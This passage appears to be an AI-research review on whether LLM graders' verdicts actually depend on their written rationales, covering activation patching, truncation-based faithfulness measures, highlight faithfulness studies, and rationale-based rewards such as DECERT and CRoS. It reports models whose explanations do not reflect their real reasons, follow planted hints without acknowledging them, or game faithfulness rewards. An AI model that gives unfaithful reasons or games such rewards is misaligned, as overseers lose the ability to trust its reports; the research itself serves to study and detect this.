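To test whether the probe's direction influenced answers, the team steered the models along it at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than steering by the same amount in random directions. When steered, one model falsely wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave an answer that followed from that claim. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible, so its text did not support its changed answer.

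However, strong steering may also damage a model's reasoning. GPT-5-mini classified the steered responses, and the team checked its consistency on a random sample of 200. On the first pass, it found false premises with a valid conclusion in 47, true premises with an invalid conclusion in 40, and false premises with an invalid conclusion in 108. The steering also covered the answer tokens, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering at the end of the reasoning would show whether the effect persists.

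The evidence was much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there steering had a negligible effect. The team suggests that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. Or this kind of steering may not work well on them. Like reasoning models, the graders in RationaleRM and R-Align are trained with reinforcement learning to write before they answer, so the strong results for instruction-tuned models may not carry over to these graders.

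### Patching the rationale and the answers separately

None of these experiments measures how much a grader's verdict depends on its written reasons. An experimenter could measure this by patching activations at the token positions of those reasons and comparing the effect with that of patching at the positions of the two answers.

The experiment needs two runs. In the first, answer B contains a factual error, the rationale names it, and the grader prefers A with a score of +3. For the second, the experimenter moves the error to A and supplies a rationale that names it there, and the score is −1. Neither rationale states a conclusion. The experimenter then repeats the second run with two different patches:

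1. The activations at the rationale's positions come from the first run, and those at the answers' positions stay as they were.
2. The activations at the answers' positions come from the first run, and the experimenter holds those at the rationale's positions at their second-run values.

The second patch must hold the rationale fixed. Otherwise, the patched answers would also change the rationale's activations, and the experiment would no longer separate the two routes.

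If the scores after the two patches are +2 and 0, the normalized effects are 0.75 and 0.25. Most of the difference between the runs then passes through the rationale's positions. (The two effects need not add up to 1, because the verdict may depend on a combination of both sources.)

| Effect at the rationale | Effect at the answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The verdict depends mainly on what the grader wrote or worked out while writing |
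| Low | High | The verdict comes directly from the answers, though the rationale may still be true |
| Moderate | Moderate | Both routes contribute |
| Low | Low | The verdict changes only if both change, or the information is stored elsewhere |

The model could store information in the instruction tokens between the answers and the rationale, where Cox and colleagues put their probe. These tokens therefore need to be patched separately.

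Activations at the rationale's positions can hold more than its words express, so a large effect there would not by itself show that the words matter. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports patching activations from single tokens of written solutions to school maths problems. These activations often contained information that could lead to the right answer, even when the written solution reached a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends this kind of patching to 25 tasks.

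The experimenter should therefore also paste the first run's rationale into the second run as plain text, so that the grader processes it afresh. If the text restores as much of the score as the patch did, the words are probably responsible. If it restores much less, the score depended on information the grader had computed at those positions but not written down.

A simpler version, which keeps the same answers in both runs and changes only the rationales, would be less useful. Patching every layer at all the rationale's positions would reproduce the first run exactly, so the effect would be 1 for any grader whose score had changed, and we would learn no more than from swapping the text. Patching one layer at a time, or only the words that name the defect, could still show which layers or words influence the score.

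Mimicry creates a different problem. The length grader in the worked example keeps its verdict when the error moves, so its two scores would be nearly equal and the normalized effect would be meaningless. Dropping such pairs, as Vasava and Jiang did, would discard the clearest cases of mimicry, so the results should include the share of pairs whose score barely changed.

The patches also need controls for general disruption. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) provides the closest model for these. It starts with a run that includes written reasoning, replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measures

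max(0, log P(*y* | original run) − log P(*y* | patched run))

where *y* is a reference answer. It then does the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. This control is necessary because the formula counts any rise in probability as 0, so even random disturbances have an average effect above zero. For a grader, activations from a run with different reasons would be a better source than activations from a run without any, because they would change the content without removing the usual format. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) adds another useful control, which is to insert random activations in place of real ones.

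The experimenter should also match the two rationales in length, so that the positions line up, and measure logits instead of probabilities. When Xu made a grader answer with a single letter, the other verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, so a patch could shift the logits considerably without making any of them visibly more likely.

No published study appears to have run this full experiment on a grader. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) comes closest to the half that concerns the graded answers. Its evaluators wrote reasoning before judging solutions that had a correct final number but flawed steps. The researchers added one to that number to make it wrong, and patched the resulting activations into the original run. The evaluators' activations then represented the solution's reasoning as less valid, and their written reasoning excused or overlooked the flaws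 less often. A feature of the graded answer can therefore shape an evaluator's reasons. But the patches changed the solution and not the evaluator's own text, so they don't show how much the verdict depended on that text.

The remaining work is feasible because the graders in R-Align and RationaleRM started from Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and Sitaram have already read the activations of models of all three sizes. Researchers could address the question directly by running the two patches on the three versions of a grader from the before-and-after test proposed earlier. If reference training makes verdicts depend on the written reasons, the effect of patching at the rationale's positions should be largest in the version trained with a reference reward. If it mainly makes the grader better at noticing defects, more verdicts should change when the error moves,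 but the rationale's share of the effect need not grow.

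## What happens outside grading when models are trained on human explanations

Nobody appears to have measured how training on reference reasons changes a grader's dependence on its own reasons, but researchers have run similar experiments on other models. They trained puzzle solvers, text classifiers and image models on explanations from people or stronger models, then tested how much the answers depended on what the models wrote or highlighted. The most direct of these experiments is in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, which a mostly Stanford team released in April 2026.

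### Causal importance and sufficiency of reasoning

To measure the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), the team cut off a model's reasoning after each token and made it answer at once. Let *y* be the answer the model gives after its full reasoning of *T* tokens, and *p*(*k*) the probability of *y* after only the first *k* tokens. Then

CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*(*k*), *p*(*T*)), with the sum running over *k* from 1 to *T*.

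JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model gives its answer a probability of 1 from the first token, CIR is 0. If the probability of *y* jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through the text, CIR is 0.5. CIR is a truncation test averaged over every possible cut, so it measures text dependence.

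The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is a property of the text instead. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to recover it twice, once with the question in view and once without:

SR = 1 if *ŷ*(*q*, *t*′) = *ŷ*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

Here *q* is the question, *t*′ is the reasoning without the answer, and *ŷ* is GPT-4o-mini's conclusion. SR is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still score 1. A model could also write a complete solution that doesn't affect its answer, which would give a high SR and a low CIR.

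### Training on outcomes alone

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. The model trained on 20,000 examples of each task and was rewarded only for its final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning hardly changed the answer.

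On many of these tasks, the model didn't need to reason in writing. The team also trained copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote reasoning were on average 5 points less accurate than those that answered directly, while on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate.

Outcome reward can also make models depend more on their written steps. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51. Among the puzzles, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Models seem to learn to rely on written steps when they can't get the reward without them.

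Most of the reasoning that had little effect was too unconvincing to look like mimicry. Models often wrote a vague plan or restated the task. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. A reward for matching references would rule out text like that, but the model might then write more presentable reasoning that still had little effect on its answers.

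### Fine-tuning on expert reasoning

The team tested this possibility, in effect, on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero. They included rotating and editing matrices, counting bits, small sudokus, futoshiki and problems from the game of Go. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. The team fine-tuned the small model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers, then trained it with the same outcome reward as before. These are the approximate values at the end:

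| Expert solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Fine-tuning on a few solutions also raised CIR and SR in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This is the best evidence against the worry about mimicry. The fine-tuning taught the model only to imitate a text, but its answers came to depend on that text much more. Every row of the table used the same outcome reward, yet CIR fell during training when the model started without expert solutions and rose when it started with them.

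One matrix puzzle suggests why. The trained model had to reverse each row of a matrix and then keep only the last two columns. It wrote out the intermediate matrix after each operation. A small model would struggle to solve this without writing out the steps, so once it has learned to write them, using them is the easiest way to earn the reward. Similarly, as argued earlier, a grader that has had to find a defect may learn to use that defect in its verdict.

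This result comes from small models trained on solutions written by a stronger model, not by people. CIR also tends to rise with the length of the reasoning (correlation 0.7 in the 1.5B model), and expert solutions are much longer than a one-line plan. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result, since accuracy and SR also improved, but fine-tuning on equally long solutions to the wrong problems would help check this.

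Fine-tuning can also teach a model steps it would never have written by itself. The rewards in RationaleRM and R-Align can't do that, so they may be less able to teach a grader a new way of judging.

### Classifiers that highlight words

Earlier researchers studied a simpler kind of explanation, in which a classifier labels a text and highlights the words that supposedly led to the label. People highlight the same texts, so agreement is easy to measure. Dependence is easy to measure too, because an experimenter can delete words. If *p*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence in its label for text *x*, and *h* is the set of highlighted words, the two standard measures are

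comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *h*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*h* alone)

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 30%, and with nothing else it is 85%. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. Faithful highlights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (This sufficiency is a different measure from SR, for which higher is better.)

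In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained one network to classify texts and another to highlight words. Among the methods that used human highlights, training the highlighter only to match people gave the best agreement with those highlights and the best accuracy, but the worst faithfulness, averaged over five datasets. This training didn't link the two networks, so the highlighter could learn what people highlight without learning anything about the classifier.

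The team then added a penalty for low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.142 to 0.319 and sufficiency improved from 0.255 to 0.167. On two other datasets with scores for both versions, the highlights' agreement with people's changed by less than 0.01. So the classifier came to rely more on its highlights, which stayed about as human-like as before.

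The same kind of penalty can also make a classifier depend on words that people would not choose. In one comparison, Chan and colleagues fixed the highlights in advance, using either the words people had highlighted or the words they had left out. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 for the human highlights and 0.242 for the left-out words, with almost the same accuracy. Sufficiency was better for the human highlights, at 0.249 against 0.357. High comprehensiveness therefore shows that a classifier uses certain words, but not that it should use them.

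Human-like highlights can also mislead people about what a model decided. In a small study, five annotators looked at highlighted reviews and guessed whether a model had classified each one as positive or negative. For one older method, retrained to match human highlights, they guessed right 41% of the time, worse than chance. Its classifier received only the highlighted words, so it depended on them completely, but it often gave the wrong label even though the highlights pointed to the right one.

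### Where agreement and faithfulness trade off

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, linked the two networks more closely, so that the classifier's errors also changed the highlighter. They trained the highlighter to match the words people chose, to be faithful, or both. The two datasets are e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and CoS-E, which has multiple-choice questions about common sense. The agreement score in the table, from 0 to 1, measures how well the highlighter ranks the words people chose above the rest.

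| Dataset and training | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, match people | 0.841 | 0.313 | 0.177 |
| e-SNLI, be faithful | 0.596 | 0.305 | 0.000 |
| e-SNLI, both | 0.871 | 0.309 | 0.040 |
| CoS-E, match people | 0.768 | 0.183 | 0.210 |
| CoS-E, be faithful | 0.669 | 0.280 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E, both | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.149 |

On e-SNLI, the combined training gave the best agreement with little loss of faithfulness. On CoS-E, adding human highlights to faithfulness training raised agreement but more than halved comprehensiveness. This may be because the words people highlight in a common-sense question are only part of what a model uses to answer it. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also varied the share of training texts with human highlights from 0.1% to 100% and found no clear effect on faithfulness.

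The combined method was also tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that catches models relying on shared words instead of meaning. Compared with a version trained without either goal, comprehensiveness rose from 0.272 to 0.320 and sufficiency improved from 0.305 to 0.071, but accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. The model depended more on its highlights, but this did not reduce its reliance on shared words.

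When the model gave a wrong label, its highlights still agreed fairly well with human ones (0.735, compared with 0.883 for right labels). Sufficiency was about three times worse (0.157 against 0.049), and the paper takes this as a sign that the model relied less on the highlights. But comprehensiveness barely differed (0.306 against 0.331), so the model still used the highlights, probably along with other words.

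### Image models and importance maps

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) studies models that answer questions about images. Earlier work had improved such models' accuracy by training them on maps of the image regions that people consider important, but other researchers had found improvements even with random maps. *VISFIS* therefore includes random maps as a control.

Their method passed this test. On questions where the usual answers differed from those in training, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset with program-generated maps, while random maps lowered accuracy to 33.3%. On VQA-HAT, where the maps came from people uncovering parts of blurred images, the method raised accuracy from 28.8% to 31.2%, while random maps lowered it to 27.5%.

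One of the method's training goals rewards only agreement between the map and the model's own importance scores. Used alone on CLEVR-XAI, this goal raised accuracy on the shifted questions to 41.6%. When the model was given only the important regions, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 61.2%. But when it was given only the unimportant regions, its average confidence also rose, from 55% to 64%. Confidence should have fallen, so training on agreement alone did not stop the model from using those regions.

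The full method penalised that misplaced confidence directly. It had the highest accuracy, but it agreed with the maps less than a model that had never trained on them (22.7 against 28.8, as rank correlations multiplied by 100), so its accuracy evidently didn't come from closer agreement with the maps.

Ying and colleagues then examined 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, sorted by how faithful their explanations were. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for those least like the map to about 90% for those most like it. Among the least faithful, resemblance to the map was almost unrelated to accuracy. So a plausible explanation indicated a correct answer only when it was also faithful. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and the maps came from the program rather than from people.

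Researchers could make agreement scores for graders more informative by calculating them separately for pairs where repairing the cited defect changes the verdict and pairs where it doesn't. If graders behave like these image models, only the scores from the first group would be good evidence of how well a grader judges.

### Two doubts from 2025

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens question both the value of human highlights and the usual measure of sufficiency. They trained four small language models to direct their attention to highlighted words, which improved average performance on only 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT improved by 14% at recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics but by only 1% on familiar ones. The study measured performance, so it doesn't show whether the models came to depend more on the highlighted words.

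Kamp and colleagues also found that models tended to be right more often on texts with the worst sufficiency scores, where the words outside the highlights contributed the most. They had expected good scores to identify the texts where highlights helped most. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects how the surrounding words interact with the highlighted ones. Part of the link between poor scores and correct answers may be arithmetic, because the score starts with the model's confidence in the correct label and subtracts from it, and that confidence is high whenever the model is right. Either way, a poor sufficiency score doesn't show that a model ignored the highlights.

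In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic concern that, if people and language models solve a task differently, a model that imitates human free-text explanations may describe how a person would decide rather than how it decided itself. The concern applies to earlier work that fine-tuned a small model, T5, on human explanations or put them in a model's prompt as examples.

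The test inserts a random word into a question and records whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the word. The score is the correlation between the two. Repeating the whole question in every explanation would raise a simple count of mentions, but it earns no credit here, because the explanations then mention inserted words equally often whether or not those words changed the answer.

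In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and Qwen2.5-72B has to determine whether the man is outdoors. It first answered, with 99.8% confidence, that the text didn't give enough information to tell. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it answered with 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A person might well give the same explanation, but the man was sweeping in the original version too, so the sweeping can't be what changed the answer.

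Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more accurate ones scored better on faithfulness. They did not train any model on human explanations, so their results don't show whether such training makes explanations less faithful. They also note that accurate models probably have little incentive to misreport how they answer common-sense questions, and the result might differ where people would disapprove of the real reason. People would disapprove of a grader that preferred an answer for its length, for example.

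### What carries over to graders

The puzzle experiments are the closest to grading, because the models write free text before they answer. But a matrix puzzle has more or less one route to the answer, and a model that writes out the correct intermediate matrices has nearly solved it. In grading, several routes often lead to the same verdict, so training a grader to write good reasons does less to make its verdicts depend on them.

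Grading also has fewer possible outcomes. A grader that chooses between two answers has a 50% chance of guessing its final verdict before it writes anything. Even if it stayed completely undecided until the last word and then became certain, its CIR would be only about 0.31 with base-2 logarithms. The puzzle team favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, so a grader's CIR isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 in the puzzle experiments.

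The results for highlighted words apply less directly to grading. Highlights are part of the input, so deleting them tests whether the classifier used the evidence itself, much as repairing a defect tests whether a grader used it. A written rationale adds a claim about the evidence, and the claim can be false. Someone can highlight "1920" in an answer about the Treaty of Versailles without stating whether the date is right, but someone writing a rationale has to state it.

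In UNIREX, the least faithful version used one network to highlight and another to classify, whereas a grader writes its reasons and its verdict with the same network. Sharing a network may help: when Chan and colleagues let the two parts share most of their network and trained for both goals, sufficiency on film reviews improved from 0.167 to 0.113 (lower is better), although comprehensiveness worsened slightly. But some graders give verdicts that contradict their own lists of defects, which shows that a shared network can still compute the reasons and the verdict separately.

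If the puzzle result extends to grading, reference training should raise text dependence most on pairs that a grader can't judge at a glance, such as two long proofs, one of which contains a subtle error. HelpSteer3 contains both code and general conversation, so researchers could check this prediction with the data that RationaleRM and R-Align already use.

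## Training that rewards support or dependence instead of resemblance

A grader can learn which reasons people expect without basing its verdicts on them, so several teams have tried rewards that need no reference rationale. Some teams reward rationales that support the grader's verdict. Others reward reasoning that seems to affect a model's answer, or explanations that correctly predict how the answer would change. Of these rewards, researchers have used only the first kind to train graders, and have tested the others on models that solve problems.

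### Soundness, coverage and decision support

DECERT, which Sun and colleagues introduced in October 2026, treats a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should justify the verdict by itself. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, the grader makes checkable observations about both answers and names a winner or a tie. It then combines these results into a verdict. Other language models score the rationale in three ways.

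Soundness measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on, so one drawn from a false observation scores badly even if the inference is fine.

Coverage is the share of important issues, weighted by importance, that the rationale addresses with valid claims. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these issues after reading the prompt and both answers, without seeing any rationale or verdict.

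Decision support measures whether the verdict follows from the verified claims. It needs a separate score because a rationale can cover the right issues without clearly supporting its verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 covered more of the human reasons than any other grader, but its rationales implied its own verdict only 70.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The overall quality score, *Q*, is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 judgments in three ways and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05:

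| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The combined score also fell in about a fifth of cases where the team had only added true but irrelevant details.

Coverage is the weakest of the three. On 500 examples, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had listed, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. DECERT needs no reference explanations, but its issue list plays much the same role as EnGRICH's checklist. A grader can therefore still earn credit for predicting which issues another model will list as important.

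### Minimum support with two criteria

Let *d*ₖ be how far A beats B on criterion *k*, from −1 to 1, and *w*ₖ the criterion's weight, with the weights summing to 1. The verified claims in a rationale narrow *d*ₖ to an interval from *L*ₖ to *U*ₖ. If they don't settle anything about a criterion, its interval stays at −1 to 1. With *v* = 1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B, the minimum support is

*M* = *v* Σ *w*ₖ (*L*ₖ + *U*ₖ)/2 − Σ *w*ₖ (*U*ₖ − *L*ₖ)/2

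The first sum uses the midpoint of each interval, and the second subtracts the remaining uncertainty. *M* is therefore the support for the verdict in the worst case consistent with the rationale. The decision-support score is (1 + *M*)/2.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4. A rationale establishes that A is more accurate, because B dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920, but it doesn't mention clarity. Then *M* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the score is 0.6. Other rationales would score as follows:

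| What the rationale establishes | Verdict | *M* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate | A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A is more accurate, clarity is tied | A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A is more accurate, B is clearer | A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A is clearer | A | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| A is more accurate | B | −1.0 | 0 |

Ignoring clarity lowers a grader's score as much as stating that B is clearer, so the grader can't raise its score by omitting the losing answer's strengths.

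### Pairs of judgments with the same verdict

Sun and colleagues took about 12,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3 and collected eight judgments of each, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They scored every judgment as

(*O* + 0.5*Q*) / 1.5

where *O* is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict always scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33. If the eight judgments included both, the best and worst became a training pair. If all eight were correct, the team paired the judgments with the highest and lowest *Q*, provided that the difference was more than 0.25. These same-verdict pairs made up about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs.

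The team first fine-tuned each grader on the best judgments, then trained it to make the better judgment in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Because GPT-4o supplied some of the judgments, a grader could learn from cases it would always have got wrong by itself. When all eight judgments were wrong, the team discarded them.

One same-verdict pair concerns how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while B makes a conversion error and gets about five minutes. Both judgments prefer A. The one that does so because of B's error has a *Q* of 0.98. The other, which accepts five minutes as correct and mainly criticises B's presentation, has a *Q* of 0.49.

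Both judgments nevertheless received full marks for decision support, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Correctness has a weight of 0.4 for science questions, so if the program had treated it as unresolved, the second judgment could have scored no more than 0.6. The program seems to have counted correctness as a win for A even though the rationale's reason was false. In this case, the problem did show up in the soundness and coverage scores.

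### DECERT's results

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and compared them with the 8B R-Align grader, which also started from Qwen3-8B. "Both orders" is the share of pairs the grader judges correctly both before and after the answers are swapped.

| Grader | HelpSteer3, one order | HelpSteer3, both orders | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 63.9% | 45.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
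| Llama, outcome only | Not reported | Not reported | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama, DECERT | 73.0% | 60.0% | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, untrained | 65.2% | 53.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen, outcome only | Not reported | Not reported | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| R-Align 8B | 70.4% | 56.7% | 72.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen, DECERT | 71.5% | 62.9% | 76.2% | 52.0% |

DECERT doesn't train on swapped answers, but it raised both-orders accuracy by up to 14.8 points over the untrained model, with the largest gain for Llama on HelpSteer3. Fine-tuning on the best judgments alone accounts for 8.9 of those points. There is no outcome-only figure for HelpSteer3, so it is unclear how much scoring the reasons contributed. On the other two benchmarks, DECERT beat outcome-only training by 2.7 to 3.7 points. Part of that advantage could come from DECERT having more training pairs, since an outcome label can't rank judgments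 that are all correct.

DECERT's Qwen grader also beat R-Align on every measure in the table, most clearly in both-orders accuracy on HelpSteer3, even though R-Align used far more preference pairs (109,000). But DECERT's graders also learned directly from GPT-4o's judgments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding support instead of resemblance.

The improvement under swapping shows that DECERT's graders depended less on answer order, a cue that rationales don't normally mention. But their verdicts didn't necessarily depend more on the reasons they cited.

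To test whether the rationales responded to evidence, the team also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. The share of new rationales that reflected the edit rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The share that repeated outdated claims fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen.

This comes close to the repair test described earlier, but it scores the rationale, not the verdict. The length grader in the worked example would pass because it names the factual error wherever the experimenter moves it. Also recording whether each verdict changed would have made this a test of reason dependence.

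### Why valid support can leave the cause open

DECERT calculates its score from the prompt, the answers, the rationale and the verdict, so two graders that write the same text get the same score, as with a reference reward. In 95 of the 100 pairs in the worked example, the length grader would name a real and decisive error in the losing answer. Its rationale would be sound and support the verdict, even though the grader would have chosen that verdict by length.

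In the other five pairs, the grader names an error in the answer it prefers, so decision support falls. But those verdicts are wrong, so an outcome reward would already penalise them. Decision support adds information mainly when a correct verdict comes with a poor argument, but this grader's arguments are good whenever its verdicts are right.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the grader actually makes its decisions. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) rewards problem-solving models for reasoning that is consistent and supported by evidence. It likewise describes faithfulness as a property of the written text, not of the model's internal computation.

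### Keeping rationales that predict the preference

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, use a simpler test of support to train graders of generated images. Their method, PARROT, begins with a large model that sees two images and the human preference and writes a rationale for that preference. The same model then receives the images and the rationale without the label, and chooses again. PARROT keeps the rationale only if

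argmax P(*y*′ | *x*, *z*) = *y*

where *x* is the pair of images with the user's request, *z* is the rationale and *y* is the preferred image. About 72% of rationales passed. A smaller model then learned to write the surviving rationales and choose an image without seeing the label.

A rationale can pass this test without giving good reasons. The template has the model name a winner for each aspect of the images, so the model can often recover the preference by copying those winners from the rationale. It also still sees the images and may choose correctly without using the rationale. The filter probably removes mainly rationales that didn't follow the label or plainly contradicted the images.

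The trained grader was more accurate than one trained to imitate the larger model's ordinary judgments. Its advantage ranged from 4.7 points on one image-editing benchmark to 17.3 on another. But PARROT also showed the larger model the correct preference before it wrote, whereas the comparison grader presumably learned some wrong verdicts. A version that used the labels without the filter would show how much the filter contributed.

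Training on rationales written to fit a label can make a model's reasons and answers more consistent. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), this training raised consistency by about 9 points over the base model and 7 points over a model trained with an outcome reward. According to the paper, the model learns from examples in which the rationale and answer always match. But a model could make them match either by deriving the answer from the rationale or by deriving the rationale from the answer.

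Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, object to a related method, rewarding rationales that lead an outside model to the correct label. They argue that this encourages persuasive justifications and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. For instance, a rationale disclosing that length influenced the grader would give the outside model a poor argument for the correct verdict.

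### Scrambling the order of the reasoning

Researchers can also use tests of text dependence as training rewards. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) rewards reasoning if shuffling its steps makes the final answer less likely. The idea is that shuffling should affect a model that is following the argument, even though no step is removed or made false.

The program treats each line of the reasoning as a step and creates two scrambled versions. It requires a substantial change of order. With four steps, for example, at least three of the six possible pairs of steps must end up in reverse order. The score is

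*F* = ℓ(*s*) − (1/*M*) Σ ℓ(*s*ⱼ)

where *s* is the original reasoning, the *s*ⱼ are the *M* = 2 scrambled versions, and ℓ is the average log probability per token of the original answer. If ℓ is −0.1 for the original text and −0.5 and −0.7 for the scrambled ones, *F* is −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5.

These differences vary greatly between questions, so the team used only their rank. The model produces eight responses to each question, and the program ranks the correct ones by *F*. The lowest-ranked response loses 0.3 from its reward, the highest gains 0.3, and the others are spaced evenly between. If five of the eight are correct, their rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Wrong answers get no reward for dependence.

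However, Yu and colleagues calculate ℓ with a frozen copy of the original model, not the model they are training, so the score measures how much the order of the text affects the frozen copy. As with a reference reward, a text-driven model and a direct one would earn the same CRoS reward if they produced the same outputs. CRoS may encourage orderly arguments that a model is likely to use, but it doesn't measure whether the trained model uses them.

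### Accuracy, acknowledged hints and sycophancy

The team trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. The two right-hand columns cover cases where a planted hint changed the model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one the hint suggested. They show the share of those responses that acknowledged the hint's influence, first as judged by a language model and then by a stricter keyword search.

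| Training | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hint acknowledged | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome reward | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.3% |
| Outcome plus truncation (Early Answering) | 34.2% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Outcome plus CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 7.2% |
| Outcome plus inserted errors | 43.0% | 16.1% | 10.6% |
| Outcome plus SR | 43.8% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Outcome plus CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 26.0% |

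(CIR and SR are the measures of causal importance and sufficiency from the previous section.)

CRoS was more accurate than the outcome reward by 5 points on 500 problems, but by only 1.3 points on 2,500. Averaged over five difficulty levels, CRoS scored 40.2% on the larger test and the outcome reward 38.5%. The gain is therefore probably real but modest. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, CRoS scored 58.4% and the outcome reward 56.4%.

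The difference in acknowledged hints is much larger, but CRoS also made the model follow hints more often. The rate was 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after outcome training and 10.6% before any training. I multiplied these rates by the share of unacknowledged cases to roughly estimate how often the model followed a hint without acknowledging it, which gives about 14% for CRoS, 11% for outcome training and 8% for the untrained model. This estimate suggests that unacknowledged hint-following became more common overall, even though the model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed.

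The CRoS model also became less likely to refuse questions it should have refused. On one set of unanswerable questions, its refusal rate fell from 11.3% before training to 4.0%, compared with 7.6% after outcome training. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning may write an answer in that reasoning and then repeat it in its final response.

### Scoring well without using reasons better

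The rewards based on cutting reasoning short and inserting errors into it had side effects that would matter for graders. Early Answering, adapted from one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, cuts the reasoning at five points and makes the model answer after each cut. The reward is the share of cuts after which the answer changes.

A model can exploit this by not settling on an answer in its reasoning. If it guesses among ten equally likely answers, a new guess will differ from the original 90% of the time, so the test will measure high dependence. The model gets this bonus only if its original guess is correct. A grader choosing between two answers at random would change its verdict after half the cuts.

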